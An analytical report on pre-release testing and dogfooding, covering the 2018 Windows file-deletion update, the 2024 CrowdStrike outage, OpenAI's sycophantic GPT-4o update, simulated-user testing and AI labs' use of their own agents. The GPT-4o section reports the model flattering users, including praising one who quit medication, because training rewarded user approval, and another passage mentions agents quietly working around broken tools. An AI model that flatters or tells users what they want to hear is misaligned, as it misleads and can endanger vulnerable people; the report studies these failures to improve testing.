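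Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains what went wrong. After the previous update, in April 2018, users who had redirected folders complained that Windows had left them with extra, empty copies. Microsoft added code to the October update, version 1809, to remove the empty copies. This code, combined with a change to how Microsoft assembled the update, deleted the old folders even when they contained files.

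Suppose someone short of space on the C drive had redirected Documents to a new folder on a second drive but left several years of letters in the old one. The update kept the new folder and deleted the letters. The same thing happened to people who had redirected a folder to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and had not moved the files when Windows offered to. It also happened to people who had switched on automatic saving in an early version of the OneDrive program, which redirected their folders without moving the files. These people may not have known that they had an old folder.

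Microsoft wrote the deletion code after users reported a harmless nuisance, and the fix did far more damage than the original fault.

Microsoft released version 1809 on 2 October 2018 and paused the rollout two days later. Only people who had clicked "check for updates" could have received it by then. Microsoft said that data loss had been reported for 1 in 10,000 installations. The true rate may have been higher, since people who seldom opened the old folder might not have noticed yet. At the reported rate, an update to all 700 million devices would have destroyed files on about 70,000 of them. That projection assumes that those early users redirect their folders about as often as other customers do, and they may well do it more.

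### Why the earlier reports did not stop the release

Some Insiders had lost files months before the release, and the article in the forum thread dates the first reports to as much as three months before it. Windows Central says Microsoft failed to acknowledge the reports because there were too few of them, but Microsoft did not confirm this. bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* pointed out that Microsoft's account of the deletion did not explain why it released the update after Insiders had reported the bug.

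Microsoft's remedy suggests that the number of reports mattered. On 9 October, the company added a field to the Feedback Hub, the program Insiders use to report problems, so that they could indicate how severe a problem was. It expected this to help it monitor the most serious faults "even when feedback volume is low". A month later, it said it was still looking for better ways to detect high-impact faults that few users report.

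Ranking defects by number of reports can hide a serious one. Suppose, for example, that 300,000 volunteers test an update with two defects.

| | Misplaced icon | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who meet it | 3,000 (1 in 100) | 30 (1 in 10,000) |
| Share of them who report it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Reports | 60 | 6 |
| Time that each person loses | 1 minute | 20 hours |
| Time lost by those who report it | 1 hour | 120 hours |

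People are ten times as likely to report deleted files as the icon problem, but the icon problem still gets ten times as many reports. A developer who fixes bugs in order of report count will fix the icon first and may never get to the deleted files. Multiplying each count by the harm to each person puts the deleted files first by a factor of 120.

Counting reports is useful because several people describing the same fault are less likely to be wrong than one. Facebook's bot filtered customers' complaints this way. A person who can't find a folder after an update may have forgotten where it was, and many of the Insiders' reports lacked detail or used the wrong terms, according to the article in the forum thread. Microsoft's engineers may have seen some of the reports and taken them for user error. The number and quality of the reports could both have contributed, and outsiders cannot tell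 which mattered more.

A severity field addresses only the first of these problems, and only partly, because an irritated volunteer can mark a misplaced icon as severe. A stricter rule would require an engineer to follow up every report of lost data, however vague, and try to reproduce the loss before release, with one confirmed case enough to stop the update.

Telemetry was unlikely to make up for the missed reports. In *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience*, Liles and Mauceri (2019), two members of Microsoft's Windows data science team, describe how the company decided whether an update was ready. Microsoft set a target for each of just over 1,000 measures and scored each measure by its distance from its target. Windows leaders reviewed the results several times a week, starting with the areas that were proportionally farthest from their targets. One target was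 that no more than 0.15 per cent of attempts to open a new tab in the Edge browser should fail. In their example, the rate was 0.07 per cent, so the measure got a full score of 100.

If Microsoft had measured the loss of files against the same target, version 1809 would have passed easily, because 0.01 per cent is a fifteenth of the 0.15 per cent limit. That limit is sensible for browser tabs but far too lenient for people's documents. Probably no measure would have counted the loss as a failure anyway, since the update installed correctly and the deletion code worked as written. A dashboard like this can show that the average experience of Windows is improving while a few people are losing everything in a folder.

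### Would more internal use have saved the files?

Internal use probably would not have caught the file-loss fault in the 2018 Windows 10 update. If employees had been typical users, a group of 2,000 would have had about an 18 per cent chance of including anyone who lost files, according to the exposure formula. Their real chance was probably lower, because they installed each build over another recent one. Windows Central reports that Insiders who upgraded this way were less likely to encounter the fault, which mostly affected people upgrading from the April version or older builds. Microsoft's chief information officer had described this difference between employees' and customers' upgrades in 2008.

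An employee who did lose files would have been better placed than an Insider to describe exactly how their folders were set up and to take the computer to the team responsible, and colleagues would have been less likely to dismiss the report. So internal use might have improved the response to the fault even though it did little to expose it.

Better use of the Release Preview ring would have been more promising. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (2018) introduced the build to Insiders on 18 September, but an entry added later shows that Release Preview received it on 2 October, the day it became available to everyone. The ring was meant for rehearsing customers' upgrades, but Insiders in it had no time to find faults before the public release. The seekers found the problem instead, and within two days their losses had led Microsoft to withdraw the update. Microsoft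 followed the usual order with the corrected version, releasing it to the Slow and Release Preview rings on 9 October and to the public on 13 November.

A scripted test could also have caught the fault. A tester would redirect a folder, leave a file in the old one, install the update and check whether the file was still there. This takes less than an afternoon, but someone has to think of it. According to the article in the forum thread, the testers Microsoft dismissed in 2014 might not have thought of it.

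### CrowdStrike's two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, protects companies' computers against attack. It relies on a program called the sensor, which runs on each computer and watches for suspicious behaviour. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor everything on the machine and is hard for an attacker to disable. But a fault there can crash the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program that fails usually stops only itself.

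CrowdStrike updated its customers' computers in two ways. One was to issue a new version of the sensor itself. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), each version went through automated tests, then to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered as early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

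The other kind of update, Rapid Response Content, was a data file that specified which patterns of behaviour the existing sensor should look for. CrowdStrike checked each file with a program called the Content Validator and then sent it out. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 24 September 2024 that the company issued 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each to all customers in one session. It had not treated them as code, he said, because they were "strictly configuration information" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

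CrowdStrike took this shortcut to deliver updates quickly. Attackers' methods can change within minutes, and testing a file on employees' computers for six hours leaves customers without its protection during that time. But the sensor acted on the data as soon as it arrived, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code.

### The twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the sensor for almost five months:

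1. On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11, which could detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 values for the sensor to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. In the tests and in the first four sets of detection rules, the entry for the 21st value was a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor therefore never needed to look at that value, and the mismatch did no harm.
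3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new sets of rules, one of which required something specific in the 21st value. The Content Validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the file.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

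Meyers compared this to moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board.

CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Any Windows computer that ran version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's sensor and received the file in that time was at risk. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and at first someone had to go to each one, restart it and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online. During the outage, airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres lost their systems. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage had cost $5.4 billion.

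Internal use had already missed the fault once by then. CrowdStrike says that version 7.11 went through its usual procedure for sensors, which included use by its own staff. No number of staff could have triggered the crash, because no rule yet made the sensor look for the 21st value. Customers ran the same version for months without trouble. Similarly, using Knuth's compiler could not reveal faults in the instructions that went unused.

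The sensor's code and its data were each harmless until CrowdStrike combined them, so using the code internally in February gave little assurance about the data released in July. To find such a fault, staff have to use each new file with the sensor versions that customers have.

### Would internal use have stopped the crash?

In this case it very probably would have, if employees had received the new file first and the company had waited for the result. The fault needed no unusual folder or rare hardware, only a Windows computer with a recent sensor. Suppose, cautiously, that half of such computers would have crashed within an hour. The chance that ten employees' computers would all have survived is

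0.5^10 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The other conditions would also have been easy to meet. Nobody could overlook the blue screen that Windows shows when it crashes, or mistake it for an intended feature, and ten crashes in the same office would hardly have gone unreported.

The employees would have needed to use Windows, though, because the update did not affect Macs or Linux machines. An internal group that mostly used Macs might have missed the fault, much as Facebook employees with iPhones missed faults on Android. CrowdStrike would have needed to watch for computers that stopped connecting as well as for error reports, because a crashed computer may be unable to send a report. It later measured the recovery this way, by comparing the number of connected sensors with the number a week earlier.

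Cybersecurity Dive concluded from CrowdStrike's first report that the company needed to use its updates internally and try them on a small group of machines before sending them to everyone. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* likewise emphasised that the company had relied on its validator to approve these updates instead of trying them on computers that ran the sensor.

The second criticism suggests a simpler remedy than dogfooding. A single Windows test computer that ran the sensor and loaded each new file before release would probably have crashed too. The outage is therefore strong evidence for testing updates on a real machine, but weaker evidence for having employees do their work on one. Employee use matters more for catching faults that depend on what people do with their computers.

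A gradual release would have limited the damage even without an internal stage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of its customers' machines and waited, the file might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike made the sensor supply all 21 values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also changed its tools to detect a mismatch in the number of values when engineers build the sensor. It added automated tests that use a specific requirement in every field, and it now tests each new set of rules instead of relying on a test of the first. Two outside firms began reviewing the sensor's code.

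Meyers also told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike now treats content updates as code, which he did not think was standard in the industry. Employees use them first, then early adopters, then the rest of the customers, who can choose to wait longer or refuse an update. When Representative Morgan Luttrell asked what would happen if the same thing occurred again, Meyers replied that CrowdStrike would detect the problem internally before customers got the update.

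Meyers also said that nobody had broken the company's procedures on 19 July. The validator had been in use for over a decade, and he knew of no earlier failure of this kind. But ten years without a failure could not rule out one every few years, and even that rate is unacceptable for a disaster on this scale. If such failures happened at random, on average once every three and a third years, the chance of getting through ten years without one would still be about 5 per cent (e^−3).

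CrowdStrike could have learned from another security firm, Symantec. Swalwell reminded the subcommittee that a faulty Symantec update had also crashed customers' computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing its updates in stages, moving code out of the kernel and adding a way to restore computers automatically to a working state.

It is less clear whether anyone inside CrowdStrike had raised concerns. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, cited a Semafor article in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that the company put speed before quality. He asked in writing how many complaints about quality control its employees had made in the past year. CrowdStrike gave no number in its written reply and denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage.

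Customers who wait for a later one of the new rings avoid the first effects of a bad update, but they go without the latest protection against attackers in the meantime. Meyers suggested that customers put some test machines in the early adopters' ring and let their most critical systems wait. This works only if enough customers volunteer machines that resemble everyone else's. If all hospitals wait, for example, a fault that affects only hospital software will get through the early ring unnoticed and reach them all later.

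## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the testers who thought it felt wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT even though some of its own experts had said that the new version felt slightly off, much as Microsoft had released its 2018 update to Windows 10 despite some volunteers' reports of lost files. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

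One user wrote that they had given up their medication for a spiritual journey, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up'*. Another jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the second exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

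OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### How the flattery got in

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers to sample requests and making the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened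 the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.95. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the scores are

honest: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59.

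If the main signal counts for only 40 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.77. Training would then make the model more flattering, although neither answer has changed.

### The checks before release

OpenAI put the new model through four kinds of check:

1. Automated evaluations scored its answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality.
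2. Internal experts spent a good deal of time talking to it. These were experienced designers of model behaviour who knew OpenAI's written principles for its models well, and the company called their sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. A bad result here could block a launch.
4. A small number of customers used it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of users. OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

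None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The automated results and the A/B test both looked good. Four employees told the Times that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The version was known internally as HH. Some of the experts thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions, and it chose to release it.

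The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. If people press thumbs-up when ChatGPT flatters them, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and the extra flattery will improve its test results. Testing on more users would have made the measurement more precise without fixing this problem.

### What a person could notice

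A crash counter can't detect flattery, because the program still works. The fault is that ChatGPT praises good and bad ideas alike. A customer who asks about one business idea may be pleased with the answer and see nothing wrong, since some ideas deserve praise. An expert can find the fault by trying dozens of requests and noticing that the praise never varies, or by proposing something foolish on purpose. Flattery may also be pleasant at first and become tiresome or harmful after many conversations. In its first account, OpenAI attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback.

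The experts had therefore encountered the fault and told the company that something was wrong, but accounts differ on how clearly they had recognised it. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem there but did not name it in its test results.

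In either case, response to the testers' concerns was the condition that clearly failed. At Microsoft in 2018, the reports may have been too few or too vague for anyone to act on. At OpenAI, the decision-makers knew about the experts' doubts but gave more weight to the customers' approval, which the company later called "the wrong call".

The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it does not say how often its experts had disliked an update that turned out well. If they objected to most changes in tone, their objection to HH was weak evidence against it. A firm can learn how much to trust its testers by recording their verdicts before each launch and comparing them with customers' later reports.

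### Short trials and daily use

The testers in this case were specialists who tried the model briefly. Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes employees using HH for their own work over weeks, as Microsoft's programmers used Windows NT. The case is therefore good evidence that experienced people can sense a fault that doesn't show up in the figures, but only indirect evidence about dogfooding.

Longer use might have made the fault more obvious. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already lonely may have used it more. Still, a designer testing the model for an afternoon could not have seen such a pattern.

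Employees who use a chatbot for work may still never encounter the worst of the harm. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Later in 2025 it estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. If 20 testers were typical users, the chance that at least one of them would be in that group is

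1 − (1 − 0.0007)^20 ≈ 0.014,

or about 1 per cent. For 2,000 employees using it daily it would be about 75 per cent. But such an employee might be the last person to report a fault. In March 2025, a month before the update, people wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about incredible conversations in which ChatGPT had understood them as nobody ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, company leaders recognised these messages as a sign of new behaviour, but the people who sent them were not complaining.

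The previous version, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH, was sycophantic too. It had been ChatGPT's default since late March, so employees who used the public version had a month to become familiar with it. Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering and annoying. OpenAI kept the March version anyway, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

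### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as formal reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first account of the update thin, compared its second account to a good post-mortem of an outage.

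Flattery did decrease with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an average sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5 on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. A model will usually improve on what it is trained for, so results from real use are more convincing. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. However, these figures come from a random sample of individual answers and could miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

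A related weakness did reach users. In October, OpenAI ran new tests of the mid-August version of GPT-5, using difficult conversations in which users seemed to be losing touch with reality or becoming too attached to ChatGPT. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version avoided unacceptable answers in only 27 per cent of the mental health cases and 51 per cent of those about emotional reliance. An update released on 3 October raised these figures to 93 and 98 per cent. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the failure rates greatly overstate how often ordinary users got such answers. But the tests did not exist when the August version launched. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made both subjects part of its standard review before release.

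These results show that OpenAI got better at measuring and training against sycophancy once it knew to look for it, but not whether the company would now hold back a model that customers like and its own experts don't. The commercial pressure to release such a model remains. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

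### Simulated users

OpenAI's experts had an impression, which is easy to overrule and hard to repeat on the next version. In two papers from 2026, Alexandre Maiorano tries to turn dogfooding of chat agents into automated checks that can be repeated for every release. Both papers are about a chat agent with marketing tools that his team was developing. The checks are tests rather than dogfooding, because nobody uses the agent for real work in them, although some of the questions came from faults that staff had met while using it.

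In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, each new build answers a bank of questions, which grew from 59 to 133. The build passes if it

- completes at least 80 per cent of tasks,
- keeps track of the conversation in at least 90 per cent of research tasks,
- answers 95 per cent of questions within 15 seconds,
- passes at least 95 per cent of safety tests, and
- cites a source in at least 80 per cent of answers that need one.

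Any result below 70 per cent of its threshold leads to rejection. Of 38 runs, 36 passed. The first two failed because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one.

Two people then judged 60 of the agent's answers, of which the automated check had accepted 40. The second person agreed with the check 63 per cent of the time. Somebody who accepted nine answers in ten without reading them would have agreed just as often:

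(2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.1 ≈ 0.63.

One reason is that the check had rejected 16 answers for being slow, and someone reading the text could not see how long an answer took. But a second language model that also judged the answers flagged 9 of the 40 accepted ones for faults such as invented features and evasive replies.

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) adds conversations with simulated users. A language model plays each user, following instructions about the user's job, expertise, goal and patience. Some users are sceptical, others friendly or impatient. Each keeps writing until it reaches its goal, gives up or runs out of turns. Another model judges the conversation. All 108 conversations take 12 minutes and cost 17 cents. Maiorano estimates that two human judges would cost $1,080.

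The simulated users exposed faults that single questions could not. In about 3 of 13 conversations where a user wanted information and then an action, the agent gave the right information but did not take the action. For example, it could identify the highest-scoring option, but when the user asked it to apply that option, it pointed them to the settings panel.

Maiorano reports that the share of conversations that passed rose from about 57 to 70 per cent as his team fixed such faults. The evidence for that improvement is weak. The 70 per cent comes from the best of 21 runs. Nine of those runs took place on the same day, with an average of 63 per cent, and the one just before the best scored 57. If each conversation independently had a 63 per cent chance of passing, a single run would reach 70 per cent about 7 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of nine would do so is

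1 − (1 − 0.07)^9 ≈ 0.48.

The team was changing the agent between runs, so some of the gain may be real. But a firm that repeats such a check until a build passes will eventually release a bad build.

Simulated users can supply some of the variety that employees lack. They don't get used to a product's quirks, and a team can give them any occupation. However, Maiorano's developers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the tests would miss any kind of customer they had not thought of, just as most Windows testers had no Chinese-language software on their machines. The agent, the simulated users and the judge all ran on Google's Gemini models, which may share blind spots. Maiorano has not checked the simulated users against real ones or the judge against human judges.

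The GPT-4o update would probably have passed these checks. They do not score flattery, so a conversation in which a friendly simulated user reached its goal while receiving constant praise would count as a success. Each conversation lasts at most eight turns, whereas some people talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over weeks. In Maiorano's system, only the question bank can stop a release automatically, so even a bad result from the simulated users would not have done so. The developers decide how to act on the other results, as OpenAI's managers did with their experts' doubts.

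OpenAI has since built simulated users to test for the harms it missed. They hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and respond to what it writes. OpenAI introduced these tests before launching GPT-5.3 Instant and used them again for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The simulated users can have conversations that few employees would ever have, but OpenAI knew which ones to simulate because customers had already had them. Maiorano wants to base future scenarios on real conversations, which would add habits that no developer had imagined, but only after some customers had used the product.

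## What AI labs have found by using their own coding and research agents

OpenAI's experts tried the GPT-4o update in short sessions. Engineers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic now use agents throughout the working day. Agents are AI models that use tools, such as a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. Both companies have described faults they found internally, and Anthropic has also described some that its staff missed.

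### How much the labs use their own agents

All the figures on AI labs' use of their own agents come from the labs themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

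In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had sped up its research significantly, but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. Both estimates could be right, because someone who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for a colleague to review it. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

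In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

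OpenAI instead measured how long its agents ran. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time. A researcher watching full time would have had to follow about three agents at once.

Agents fail often enough that staff are used to correcting them. OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, Claude clearly succeeded without correction in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged the sessions, so the figure depends on what it counted as success.

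An engineer who notices a fault may just tell the agent to try again, without reporting it. Both companies partly solve this by having software go through the sessions and count the corrections, much as Facebook's apps sent in their own crash reports. But agents may also reduce reporting. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of their main support channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because the agents are so good at troubleshooting. OpenAI counts this as progress, and it probably is, but support teams also learned from those requests what was breaking, and a tool may stay broken if an agent works around it without telling anyone.

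### How Claude Code began

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began as a side project of Boris Cherny, an engineer at the company. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code*, he said he had been experimenting with Claude through the same programming interface that customers used. One experiment ran in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and commented on the music he was listening to. After he let it run commands and write code, he began using it every day. He gave it to his team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, and the chart of daily users was "vertical, like, for days". The team decided to offer it to customers because of this growth, and Anthropic released it in February 2025.

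Nobody at Anthropic had to use Claude Code. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it. By Tom Yager's standard of free choice, the engineers' voluntary use was good evidence that Claude Code was useful to programmers.

Staff also shaped what Claude Code does. Cat Wu, its product manager, told Latent Space that most features came from people building what they wished the product had. In Every's *Transcript*, she cites the to-do list, sub-agents (helper agents that take on part of a task) and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). She thought that 70 or 80 per cent of Anthropic's technical staff used Claude Code daily, a practice they call "ant fooding". The features they added resemble the enhancements Knuth made to TeX while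 typing his book. The team planned to ask customers about connections to other companies' services, because its own engineers could not know those needs from experience.

Programmers at Anthropic and programmers elsewhere do similar work, so their usage should differ less than that of Google's staff and Buzz's users. But Anthropic's staff used Claude Code for free, and some used thousands of dollars' worth in a day, while the average customer spent about $6. A fault that wastes computing therefore costs these employees nothing, while customers pay for it or reach a usage limit.

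Cherny estimated that by the time of the podcast, Claude Code had written about 80 per cent of its own code. This is close to self-hosting, as with Windows NT. A serious fault in the agent would therefore hinder the people trying to fix it, but a slight loss of capability would hinder them only slightly.

### Worse answers in August 2025

In early August 2025 customers began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model:

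1. From 5 August, Anthropic's servers sent 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to machines configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this worse, and at the peak two days later 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong machines.
2. From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
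3. In late August, engineers rewrote the software that picks each next word and removed an old workaround that they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in another program, which sometimes made Claude overlook the likeliest word.

About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code while the first fault was active had at least one message go to the wrong machine. Their follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some customers got a run of poor answers while others got none.

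Anthropic does not say whether its staff encountered these faults. If their requests went through the same servers as customers' requests, some almost certainly did. Suppose that an employee sent 100 requests a day and that each independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of going astray. The chance of at least one doing so in a day would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55.

Follow-up messages kept going to the same wrong machine, so the bad answers would have been concentrated among fewer people, but a large staff would still have included some of those people.

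Recognising the first fault would have been much harder. Suppose that Claude fails 20 per cent of tasks on the right machines and 40 per cent on the wrong ones. With 0.8 per cent of tasks on the wrong machines, the overall failure rate is

0.992 × 20 + 0.008 × 40 ≈ 20.2 per cent.

A programmer who gives Claude 20 tasks a day would see about four failures, the same as before. If 16 per cent of the tasks go to the wrong machines, the failure rate rises to 23.2 per cent, which adds less than one failure a day. But anyone would notice Thai characters in an English answer, and after eight days Anthropic reversed the change that caused them.

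Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Growing complaints led to the investigation, but the company's privacy rules limited which customer conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic then developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. That is a sensible remedy for the first fault, because engineers had changed how those systems distributed traffic, not the model they had evaluated.

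### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Customers began complaining again in early March 2026, mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had made three changes at different times, each affecting different customers.

| Change | Dates | What customers noticed | What Anthropic had found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
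| Deletion of old reasoning in idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | No fault |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No decline in its chosen evaluations |

Customers disliked the first change. Claude can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it answers, and at the high setting it sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic made the medium setting the default, knowing that it gave slightly worse results. Customers could switch back, but most didn't, even after the company made the setting more prominent. Anthropic's engineers knew what the setting did, so they would have been more likely to switch back if the new default bothered them.

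The second change was meant to make it cheaper to return to a Claude Code session after more than an hour, by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. Claude Code keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. A bug made the program delete the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less of that record. Anthropic believes the repeated deletions also explain why some customers reached their usage limits sooner, a symptom that an employee with free use might never have noticed.

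Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and dogfooding all missed the bug. Leaving a session for an hour is not rare, since anyone with a long meeting might do it. An unrelated experiment that Anthropic was running on its internal users made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tried the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

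InfoQ (2026) says dogfooding missed all three problems partly because internal builds differed from the public one. Anthropic's explanation supports this only for the deletion bug, and only in part, because the public build often hid that bug too.

The third change added an instruction to Claude's system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words. Anthropic tried it internally for several weeks and saw no decline in performance. After customers complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 per cent drop.

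Nobody could have noticed a drop that small from daily work. Suppose that Claude's success rate fell from 80 to 77 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a person would have to compare about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

tasks from before the change with as many from after it. At ten tasks a day, each half of the comparison would take more than a year. But 300 employees would complete that many tasks in a day, so a company can detect a drop like this in its employees' work if it pools the results and their tasks stay similar.

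InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo, a customer, analysed 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact build customers use, instead of a build with new features. The drawback, as with retail upgrades at Microsoft, is that fewer people try the new features. Anthropic also promised broader evaluations of every change to the system prompt, and soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. These measures would help more with the third problem, which a few hundred people using the customers' build could still have missed.

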